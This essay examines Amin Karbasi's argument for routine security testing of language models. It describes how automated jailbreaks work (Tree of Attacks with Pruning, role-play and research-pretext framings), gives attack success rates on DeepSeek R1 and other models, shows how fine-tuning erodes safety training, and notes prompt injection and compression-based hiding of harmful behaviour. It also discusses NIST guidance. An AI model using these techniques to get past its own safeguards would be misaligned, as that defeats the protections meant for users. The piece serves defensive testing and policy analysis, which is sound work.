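# Amin Karbasi on making security testing of AI models routine

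## Karbasi's argument and its comparison with software security

Amin Karbasi is a computer scientist who works on attacking, testing and defending large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is vice president and chief AI scientist at Cisco, the networking and security company, where he leads the Foundation AI research group. His personal web page, *Amin Karbasi*, lists his earlier posts as research scientist at Google, professor at Yale and chief scientist of Robust Intelligence, an AI security start-up that Cisco bought in 2024. He is also an adjunct professor at Stanford. According to Cisco's biography of him, also titled *Amin Karbasi*, he has more than 150 publications, on subjects from optimization to privacy. He co-authored Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a security testing method in which one language model searches for ways past the safety training of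 another. He was also among the researchers who reported in January 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had complied with every harmful request in their test.

Karbasi's work supports the proposal that organisations should deliberately attack their own AI models before release and for as long as the models are in use, much as software companies do with their programs. This is a reading of his work, since none of the DeepSeek post, his 2025 tutorial abstract and his 2026 interviews about code scanning states it outright. Several parts of the proposal come from other people at Robust Intelligence and Cisco. They include the Cisco staff who build and present its security products, and Yaron Singer, co-founder of Robust Intelligence, who led Foundation AI when Cisco launched it, according to Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025).

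### The terms

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developer then gives it safety training, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. At a company conference in 2025, Cisco's DJ Sampath gave the example of asking how to hot-wire a car. If the model refuses, an attacker can ask it to play a rogue AI, claim to be writing a research paper, or ask how to activate an ignition system with a spliced wire.

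Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find and report weaknesses. In automated red teaming, software, usually another language model, writes and refines the test inputs. Cisco calls this algorithmic red teaming. A guardrail is a filter or control that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. It sits outside the model, so a company can add one to a model that somebody else built.

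In black-box testing, the tester has access only to a model's inputs and outputs, as do ordinary customers and most attackers. A single-turn test consists of one prompt and one reply, while in a multi-turn test the attacker adapts over a conversation. In the Cisco study *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that single-turn results alone may not be enough to base security decisions on.

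The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests tested, for which an attack worked. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose one attempt in twenty succeeds, attempts are independent, and the attacker gets 30 tries at each request. The rate per attempt is 5 percent, but the rate per request is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. In the DeepSeek post that Cisco published, Karbasi and his co-authors used the rate per request, measured as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which they found a jailbreak.

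### From weak safety training to repeated tests

Karbasi's argument starts from the observation that safety training leaves gaps. Hassani, Karbasi and Robey (2025) taught a tutorial called *Jailbreaking LLMs and Agentic Systems* at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In their abstract, they credited the previous two years of research with making models safer, and named OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 as notably robust. They also described an "evolving arms race between jailbreaking attacks and defenses" and called acceptable safety a work in progress. One explanation for the gaps, given in the paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Tokens Deep*, is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, so an attacker who gets the model past a refusing opening has got past most of the protection. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's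 authors, cautioned in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient.

Gaps of this kind matter more because they are inexpensive to find. Karbasi and his co-authors put the cost of their DeepSeek assessment at under $50, and Tree of Attacks needs only black-box access. A company that has never attacked its own model therefore cannot assume that others won't.

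A test result may no longer hold after a model is fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of examples. Many companies do this to finished models, using examples from their own field. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) treat it as established that fine-tuning strips out safety features even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. Researchers at Cisco found fine-tuned variants more than three times as susceptible to jailbreak instructions. Microsoft (2026) reported that small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful, so a team that checks only whether the model still does its job could miss the change. Microsoft advises running safety evaluations alongside the ordinary capability benchmarks. Cisco goes further in its product literature and tells customers to re-evaluate a model every time it is fine-tuned. This is the best-supported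 part of the argument, since researchers outside Cisco reached the same finding.

A test result can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed, because attackers learn. Early jailbreaks aimed to produce harmful text. By 2025, as Hassani and his co-presenters noted, attackers were trying to make software agents violate users' privacy and make robots do physical harm, and a test from two years earlier would have covered neither. The software around a model changes too. According to a 2025 tutorial on model security at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, some weaknesses in ChatGPT are addressed within days through changes to the surrounding software. Customers who use a model over the internet may never hear of such changes.

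This argument also implies when to test. When Robust Intelligence published Tree of Attacks, Singer said that companies should independently assess the risks of any model before using it and weigh those risks against their intended use. Thamatam (2025), a Cisco solutions engineer, gives an explicit schedule in the slides for *AI Security in Practice*, advising teams to repeat the test each time they modify the model in development, and regularly during production. In the slides for the 2025 conference talk *Security for AI*, Sampath also recommends retesting when new threats appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

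Thamatam also estimated that manually red-teaming one model takes 7 to 15 weeks, and that most businesses lack the skill for it. If that is right, no team could do it by hand after every change, and the schedule is only practical with automation. But the estimate is the sum of ten steps, and a team does several of them only once: identifying the relevant regulations, writing the test code and setting up the computing environment. Another step, retraining the model, is hardly testing. By the same figures, running the tests, analysing the results and writing the report take three to six weeks. That is much less than the full estimate, but still too slow for a model that changes every month. The slides give no source for any of these figures.

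Karbasi's closest statement to this argument is about ordinary source code. In August 2026 Cisco published an interview with him about Antares, a family of small language models that search a company's code for known kinds of vulnerability. He said that AI coding tools produce ever more code and therefore more flaws, so finding them is "not a one-time task. You have to do it over and over". Price matters when scans are repeated. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) gives Cisco's figures, in which Antares scanned 500 code repositories in about 15 minutes for less than $1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took roughly five hours and cost more than $100. In the July 2026 post with which Cisco introduced Antares, Karbasi wrote that AI in security must get beyond "impressive one-off demos". The same post includes an endorsement from Reza Shokri, a computer scientist in Singapore,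 who called for cheap, "continuous verification", also of code. Karbasi did not apply his remark to AI models himself, but doing so is reasonable because both code and models keep changing after the first check.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Software companies have long paid for penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of this older practice and should adopt its habits, including written rules of engagement, a realistic model of the attacker, and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The two professions have so far worked separately. Sinha and colleagues cite a literature review of 99 papers on AI red teams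 and 69 on cyber red teams. In those papers, no cyber team exploited an AI component, and no AI team reported scanning a system or analysing its conventional vulnerabilities.

Retesting after a change is the software security practice that carries over most easily to AI models. Programmers keep a file of old bugs and check every new version against it, so that a fixed bug cannot return unnoticed. The case for doing the same with jailbreaks is strong. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without modification on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

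Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A successful software exploit tends to work every time, as the ACL presenters pointed out, while an attack on a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, which is why testers of language models report success rates. Karbasi and his co-authors dealt with this problem by setting DeepSeek R1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. This makes a test easier to reproduce but leaves out some of the variation that users meet. The test procedure also adds noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. A company that tests once before an update and once after it may mistake that noise for a real change in safety, so each round of routine testing needs several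 runs.

AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the faulty line of code, but a language model has no such line to correct. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, for more than a decade with little progress on a fix. They don't treat the difference as absolute, because Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, nor does the insecure protocol that internet networks use to exchange routes. In those cases engineers patch the exploits they know of and add further layers of defence. For AI models the added layer is often a guardrail. This is only a partial solution when a developer has released a model for anyone to download, because users can run it without the guardrail and the developer cannot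 recall the copies.

One of Sampath's slides reads "There is no vulnerability database for AI". In conventional security, a public catalogue numbers each known flaw in each product, so customers can look up the known flaws in a given version. AI testers do have lists of attack types, and Sampath's slides map Cisco's tests to three of them, including the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. These lists help testers plan, but they don't show a buyer which attacks currently work on which model. Without a shared record of that information, each tester has to rediscover much of what others already know.

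Some researchers conclude from such differences that AI needs its own institutions, with separate disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that treating it as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure during a period of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. This reply is convincing for a deployed product, such as an AI agent with access to company files. It is less convincing for a test like the one on DeepSeek R1, which checked only whether the model itself would produce harmful text.

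Passing a test does not show that software or an AI model has no weaknesses. Suppose a tester draws 50 harmful requests at random from a list of 400, tries the same attack with each, and the model withstands them all. At 95 percent confidence, that attack could still succeed on about 20 of the 400. The result also doesn't cover different attacks or requests that nobody thought to list. Sampath's slides unintentionally include an example of a test that shows less than it seems to. In a product demonstration, a model passes 153 of 208 tests, the software recommends guardrails, and with them on the model passes all 208. The software based its recommendation on those same tests, so the perfect score shows only that the guardrails cover the known weaknesses. A fairer test would use attacks that the guardrails' makers had never seen.

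### The commercial interest

Karbasi's employers sell what he recommends. Robust Intelligence described its product as an engine that finds a model's vulnerabilities, then recommends and enforces guardrails. Cisco's successor product, AI Defense, both tests models and provides guardrails. It had roughly 400 to 500 customers in November 2026, according to *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026). *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) explains that customers can buy a standard set of tests for common weaknesses or adaptive tests that they define in plain language for their own application. The DeepSeek post recommends third-party guardrails and says its method is similar to the one in AI Defense. None of this makes the findings wrong, but a company that sells tests has little reason to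 publish those that find no problems.

Publishing the methods is the obvious remedy. The DeepSeek post gives the benchmark, the sample size, the temperature and the definition of success, but it does not describe the attack in enough detail to repeat it, and one reader commented to ask for the full procedure in order to reproduce the results. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) discloses much more. It presents a benchmark of 1,294 challenges, which Cisco released in December 2026 with open-source software for running them. The software logs every step an AI agent takes, and outsiders can rerun the same tasks on the same models. However, Sec-ACE measures how well AI agents do security work, not how well a model resists jailbreaks. Full openness is also harder for jailbreaks, because a complete description of a working attack helps attackers when the weakness has no patch. A tester can instead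 give the prompts and code privately to the model's developer and to an outside group with nothing to sell, and let that group publish whether it got the same success rate.

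## The automated tests behind the argument: from GPT-4 to DeepSeek R1

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) set out the method, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT launched. Karbasi, then at Yale and Google, was one of the paper's seven authors, most of whom worked at Robust Intelligence.

### How Tree of Attacks works

An attacker model proposes several versions of a harmful request. An evaluator model discards any that are off topic, and the rest go to the model under test. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. If no reply scores a 10, the best attempts become the starting point for another round, up to ten rounds. The attacker can be a small, freely available model.

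Mehrotra and his co-authors tried this on 50 harmful requests. They found jailbreaks for 84 percent of the requests against GPT-4 Turbo and 94 percent against GPT-4o, which they added in 2024. Against the original GPT-4 they reached 90 percent, compared with 60 percent for the best earlier method of this kind. Robust Intelligence's *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023) reported that the new method also reduced queries per attempt from about 38 to about 29. For a tester, this mainly means a smaller bill, though the company presented it as stealth because fewer queries attract less notice. Much of the reduction comes from throwing out bad attempts early. Without that step, the method needed 55 queries per request against GPT-4 Turbo instead of 23, and succeeded less often.

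Adding Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, made little difference. The researchers still succeeded with 96 percent of requests against GPT-4o, and their success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84 to 80 percent.

Robust Intelligence overstated the results when it called the vulnerability "universal across LLM technology". Against the small Llama 2 chat model, the method worked for only two of 50 requests, or 4 percent. An older attack that needs access to a model's internals had succeeded 54 percent of the time on the same model, so the 4 percent reflects the limits of the newer method as much as the strength of the model.

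### The DeepSeek R1 test

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. By the end of the month, Karbasi and five colleagues from Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1.

The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests that lets testers put the same questions to different models. The collection covers seven categories, including cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and copyright violations. The team used the 50 requests in an automated attack on R1 at temperature 0. Software detected refusals, and people checked the apparent jailbreaks. R1 complied with all 50 requests. The test cost under $50, or less than $1 per request, though that almost certainly excludes the researchers'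 time.

Days later the same six people published *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on their attack, with code. They again reported 100 percent for R1, and specified that their 50 requests came from HarmBench's "standard" group, which is separate from its copyright requests. This fits the original post, where the team described a sample covering six categories.

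### What fifty requests can rank

The team also attacked five other models. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reported the table's o1-preview figure from the Cisco post. The figures for the other four come from Sabbaghi and colleagues, and they match the range of 36 to 96 percent in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with a result from 50 random requests.

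| Model | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Success rate per request | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

Fifty requests are enough to distinguish R1 from o1-preview or Claude, but too few to distinguish it from Llama 3.1, which withstood the attack on just two requests. If R1 and Llama were equally weak, both successful defenses would be Llama's by chance about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o withstood the attack on seven requests. If it were as weak as R1, all seven successful defenses would be GPT-4o's by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so R1 was probably somewhat weaker. The order of the two best models is also uncertain, since only five requests separate them.

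The result also depends on the attack, which a larger sample would not fix. In their paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 56 percent against o1-preview, more than double the figure in the post. The interval for 28 out of 50 is about 42 to 69 percent, which doesn't overlap with the earlier one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers did not explain the change, but they may have used a stronger version of the attack. At 56 percent, o1-preview would rank behind Claude. Across the nine attack set-ups in the paper, the rate ranged from 6 to 56 percent for o1-preview and from 28 to 94 percent for GPT-4o.

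An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the attacker model. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran a version of Tree of Attacks against a small Llama 3 model, it worked for 18 percent of requests with a weak attacker and 76 percent with a stronger one. A success rate therefore describes a model and an attack together, so a buyer comparing two models needs figures from the same attack. The team ran only one attack on R1 because it had no time for others. That attack succeeded on 100 percent of requests, but weaker ones would have shown how little effort it takes to break R1.

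### Whether cheap training was the cause

Karbasi and his co-authors suggested in the post that DeepSeek's inexpensive training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods they named were reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers), step-by-step reasoning, and distillation (in which a large model trains a smaller one). The experiment provides little evidence for this, because it compared finished models from different companies, which differ in far more than their training budgets.

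Part of the suggestion conflicts with the post. The team wrote that DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from the large one, so distillation cannot have weakened the large one. Another reader asked which size the team had tested and got no reply. Reasoning alone can't explain the result either, because o1-preview is also a reasoning model and had the lowest success rate in the post.

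A better experiment would start from one base model and vary only the later training. DeepSeek came close to this in the safety tests it published with the *Nature* version of its paper in September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. The company wrote 1,120 test questions and combined them at random with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. Without the templates, 17.6 percent of V3's replies and 25.2 percent of R1's were unsafe. With them, the rates rose to 36.4 and 85.9 percent. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe replies to 12.1 percent of the questions with templates, the lowest rate among the models tested without DeepSeek's own filter. DeepSeek therefore also found R1 by far the weakest, using different questions and a different attack.

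Since V3 and R1 share a base, the cost of building that base cannot explain the gap between them. The gap must come from their later training, which differed in more than one way. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may have weakened R1's tendency to refuse, or DeepSeek may have put less effort into teaching it to refuse. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points to the second explanation, calling R1's weakness unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training, but it also reports signs that R1 was less safe than V3 and raises the question of how reasoning training affects safety. Cisco's DJ Sampath took a similar view to the second explanation, saying that "the investment has perhaps not gone into" safety, in a remark that TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes from WIRED.

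If DeepSeek's training method erodes safety, every company that copies it will inherit the problem and must test for it. If DeepSeek just did too little safety training, the remedy is to do more. The evidence so far fits either explanation, or both, so the post would have been better supported if it had reported the result without explaining it.

### What readers objected to

Several readers of the Cisco post pointed out that other models had also done badly. They were right about Llama 3.1, and the post's statement that R1 "contrasts starkly with other leading models" is fair only for some of the models in the table. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) made the related point in *Illusory Safety* that February that the safeguards of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, all of which customers could fine-tune, were as easy to remove as R1's.

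Still, later tests indicate that the gap is real. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried a common jailbreak on an updated R1 and on American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the updated R1 responded to 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. NIST was hardly neutral, since its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's own figures also show a gap, and the company had no reason to exaggerate it.

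Other readers argued that a jailbreak test makes no sense for a model with open weights, because anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards. One wrote that R1 "has no jail to break". This is true for a determined attacker with the right skills and hardware, and CAISI agrees. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, describes prompt-only tests as giving only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model.

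Most people who use an open model do so through somebody else's website or product, and the company behind that product needs to know how much protection to add. DeepSeek's tests suggest that R1 needs a great deal. Switching on DeepSeek's own filter cut unsafe replies under attack from 85.9 to 4.3 percent, but it also raised refusals of the same sensitive questions, asked without any jailbreak, from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. DeepSeek, which had no guardrail product to promote, advised developers who build on open models to add comparable controls, which is close to what Cisco recommended.

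The strongest objection is that complying with a request is not the same as causing harm. One reader wondered whether R1's answers to illegal questions were even correct. Karbasi and his co-authors did not report checking this, or whether the answers gave an attacker anything more than a web search would. Some failures on HarmBench are also trivial. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor score there largely to copyright failures, such as supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. That explanation doesn't apply to the Cisco result if its 50 requests came from the standard group, as the paper indicates.

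The R1 test measured whether a safeguard works, which is worth knowing even when a particular answer is harmless. To estimate danger, testers also have to look at what the replies contain. CAISI now does some of this by scoring how much relevant detail a reply has separately from whether the model complied. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so counting compliant replies alone would have overstated what an attacker gained. But even CAISI's biology test measures how detailed a reply is without checking whether it is accurate.

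### A known weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

By 2026 several groups had found that DeepSeek's models were vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported early on that the models handled direct harmful requests well but were brittle under attack. In February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* reported a 45 percent attack success rate for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and negligible rates for Anthropic's Claude models.

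FAR.AI tested the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026 with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model blocked every direct request, but three simple attacks had success rates of 98 to 100 percent in every domain. A public jailbreak that had circulated on social media for V3.2 still worked, and using it took about 15 minutes. FAR.AI also checked whether a jailbroken model becomes less capable, which affects how much harm it could do, and found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

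In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reported a very different result for the same model. It listed V4-Pro among three models that gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to the plain versions of the same requests. The results probably differ because the benchmark averages over a fixed set of attacks, many of which may only make a model more likely to refuse, whereas FAR.AI reported attacks that worked. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a company that relied on the average could approve a model that a stranger can break in 15 minutes. Routine tests should therefore also report the most successful attack, as CAISI does by picking the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

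Before release, DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to resist the jailbreak that people were already sharing. Mehrotra and colleagues had proposed this kind of safety training in 2023, using automatically generated attacks. After release, DeepSeek can still filter what passes through its own service, but whatever filtering was in place did not stop the attacks FAR.AI ran there. DeepSeek can act on a warning, as it did in early 2025 when, according to SecurityWeek, researchers reported a hole that exposed R1's hidden instructions and the company closed it.

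Open weights also don't make a model helpless against known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the best public jailbreak CAISI could find, though it did worse on biology. With V4-Pro, testing had found the weakness and it was public before the model came out, but nobody had fixed it.

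## What the NIST framework asks for and what it leaves open

Testing reduces risk only if somebody has to act on the results. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the US government's general guidance on who should act on results and when to test. NIST wrote it under a 2020 law, and it is meant for organisations of any size that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary and lists outcomes without prescribing how to reach them.

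NIST sorts the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and how much risk the organisation will accept. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure is the testing. Manage means deciding what to do about the results, including whether to release the system. NIST expects organisations to go through the functions repeatedly.

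### The provisions on testing

NIST comes closest to Karbasi's position in its description of the Measure function, where it writes that "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation". Under the numbered provisions, organisations should evaluate and document security and resilience (Measure 2.7), evaluate safety regularly and show that the remaining risk is within their tolerance (Measure 2.6), and monitor systems in production (Measure 2.4). Manage 4.1 adds a plan for that monitoring, with ways to collect user reports, respond to incidents and retire the system.

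Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. A company can therefore satisfy it without external testing, as long as some of the assessors didn't build the system.

The 2023 framework doesn't mention red teaming. NIST introduced it in July 2024 in a companion document on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. The profile suggests actions for the framework's provisions. Under Measure 2.7, for example, it suggests red teaming against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. Under Measure 2.6, it suggests regular checks for ways around a system's safety measures, which would include jailbreaks.

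NIST describes red teams made up of ordinary users, specialists, both, or people working with AI. It says AI-led red teaming can cost less than using people alone, and that people and AI may be better at finding different harms. This supports automated red teaming as one part of a test programme. NIST also warns that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess whether a system is valid or reliable, so a model that resists every jailbreak can still give customers wrong answers.

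The table matches each step of the testing cycle to the relevant provisions. The codes in the last column are NIST's labels for individual suggestions.

| Step | Framework (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Evaluate safety and security (Measure 2.6, 2.7); decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1) | Red-team the system (MS-2.7-007); set minimum thresholds for approval (GV-1.3-002) |
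| After a change | Plan for change management (Manage 4.1) | Verify that fine-tuning has not compromised safety and security controls (MS-2.7-008); reassess risks after fine-tuning (MG-3.1-003) |
| In production | Monitor behaviour (Measure 2.4); collect user reports and respond to incidents (Manage 4.1) | Run adversarial tests at a regular cadence (MS-4.2-001); review guardrails regularly (MS-2.5-006) |

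The profile adds most at the second step, where the framework has little beyond the words "change management". One of its suggestions, MS-2.6-003, is circular. It advises re-evaluating a fine-tuned model's safety features when the model's risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation can't know that until it has re-evaluated the model. The two suggestions in the table don't have this condition, and they fit better with the evidence that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training.

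### An illustrative example: a retailer's support assistant

In this invented example, a retailer fine-tunes someone else's model on transcripts of its own support chats and gives the model access to order records.

For Govern, the evidence would be a written policy, agreed before any testing, that names the executive who approves releases and that sets a limit, for example that attacks may extract another customer's data in at most 2 percent of the requests tested. The retailer would also keep an inventory entry for the model that includes its known problems. NIST suggests looking for known problems in public sources such as AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, so Sampath's slide was too sweeping in saying that no such database exists.

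For the framework's Map function, the retailer would record who uses the assistant, what data and systems it can access, and which failures would cause harm. Leaked addresses and unauthorised refunds matter more here than instructions for chemical weapons, so a general benchmark like HarmBench would miss the main risks.

For Measure, employees who didn't build the assistant write 300 requests for other customers' data, and an attacker model pursues each one for up to ten turns. The attack works for 6 of the 300 requests (2 percent) before fine-tuning and for 36 (12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 16 percent) afterwards. The retailer keeps the requests, the settings and the name of the attacker model so that others can repeat the test.

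Manage begins with the decision to hold the release. The retailer adds a guardrail that blocks replies containing another customer's details, then retests. The attack now works for only 3 of the original 300 requests. On 300 requests that the guardrail's builders have never seen, the attack works for 12, or 4 percent, which is still over the limit. The retailer changes the surrounding software so that the model can open only the records of the customer who is logged in, and tests again with another new set. It also checks that the assistant still answers ordinary questions, since a guardrail can block those too.

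Once the results are within the limit, the named executive approves the release. The retailer documents the remaining risk, monitors the assistant in use, and repeats the test on a schedule and after every update.

Under the framework, the retailer could instead have set its limit at 5 percent and, on the same evidence, released the assistant with the guardrail alone.

### Who sets the pass mark

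NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and the framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It advises stopping development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but gives no way to measure whether a system has reached that point.

NIST also leaves the choice of test open. In Cisco's May 2026 report, Conley and Chang observe that the NIST documents call for adversarial testing without specifying whether tests should be single-turn or multi-turn, or how testers should break down the results. They are right, although the explicit call for adversarial testing is in the profile, not the 2023 framework. The retailer could have sent each request once, found fewer failures and still claimed to follow NIST.

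There are good reasons for this flexibility. A 4 percent failure rate is tolerable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a leaked address. NIST also warns that organisations can game or oversimplify measurements, and a fixed test gives developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Fixed tests also become outdated. NIST published the framework eleven months before Tree of Attacks appeared, so if it had listed required attacks, it would have left out the method that much of Karbasi's case relies on.

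IAPS (2024), a policy institute, likewise advised NIST that evaluation guidelines should focus on outcomes rather than specific technical methods. But it also demanded that external testers get enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The framework encourages independent review but doesn't secure any of these, so developers can choose their own methods without the outside scrutiny that IAPS wanted alongside that freedom.

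The argument for fixed thresholds is that a developer who chooses the attack, the sample and the pass mark can choose ones its model will pass. Two suppliers can then both say they follow NIST while a buyer learns little about which model is safer. Conley and Chang propose holding up a deployment if the single-turn attack success rate, counted per prompt, rises by 3 percentage points in any of the three weakest areas, by type of attack or of content. They would also send a model for manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

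Both thresholds have problems. Conley and Chang took the 3 points from the largest margin of error in their single-turn results, but a single type of attack may make up only a small part of a test. If that type covers 200 prompts and succeeds on about 10 percent of them, two separate samples can differ by 6 points through chance, and a 3-point limit would stop many releases for no reason. The 15-point rule detects a gap between two kinds of test, so it would miss a model that fails 60 percent of the time in both.

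A better use of fixed rules would be to standardise what testers report. Each published result could state the attack, the number of turns and attempts, what the success rate counts, and the margin of error. Organisations would still choose their own risk tolerance, and buyers could compare models. NIST already calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and tools in Measure 2.1, and suggests in the profile that organisations publish reports on how their systems perform, but it sets no common format for jailbreak results.

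NIST has also left open whether the framework works. When it published version 1.0, NIST listed evaluating the framework's effectiveness among its future activities.

### NIST's taxonomy and the limits of defences

Even a strict pass mark could not guarantee safety. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Safety training that makes harmful replies rarer but does not eliminate them therefore leaves the model open to attack. The taxonomy also cites a result that a model cannot be used to detect and block every forbidden output, which limits what guardrails can do.

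Two of the taxonomy's six authors, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, work at Cisco, according to NIST's publication record. Anderson also co-wrote Tree of Attacks, and Cisco's post on the taxonomy lists Fordyce as a researcher in Karbasi's group, Foundation AI. Karbasi is not an author of the taxonomy. Cisco staff therefore helped write government guidance on a problem for which Cisco sells products. There is little sign that this shaped the content, since the taxonomy refers readers to free testing tools and openly describes the weaknesses of the defences that Cisco and its competitors offer.

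Testing is still useful despite the theoretical results, which show that a successful prompt exists but not how long an attacker would need to find it. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before release can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers can or will put in. The evidence supports this claim, but not the stronger one that testing makes a model safe. Vassilev and colleagues also write that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing where the stakes are high. One option for systems that read untrusted material is to design them on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. The retailer's last fix follows the same logic, because no prompt can make a model leak other customers' records if it can't open them.

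Vassilev and colleagues also support using new requests in the retailer's retest. They report that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen, so they want designers to try to break their own defences. They also identify compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, as a change that a company could easily overlook. Researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit common compression methods to make the compressed model harmful while the original appears benign. A company that tests the original but deploys the compressed version could miss the harmful behaviour.

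### Where the guidance stands in late 2026, and what EU law requires

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The notice cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect the provisions on security testing, though the revision may go further. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028. It will update the Playbook, a voluntary collection of suggested actions, after it revises the framework.

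More specific security guidance is also unfinished. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In August, the publication record for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed IR 8596 as a draft. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, whose new name replaces "AI" with "SI" for super intelligence, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

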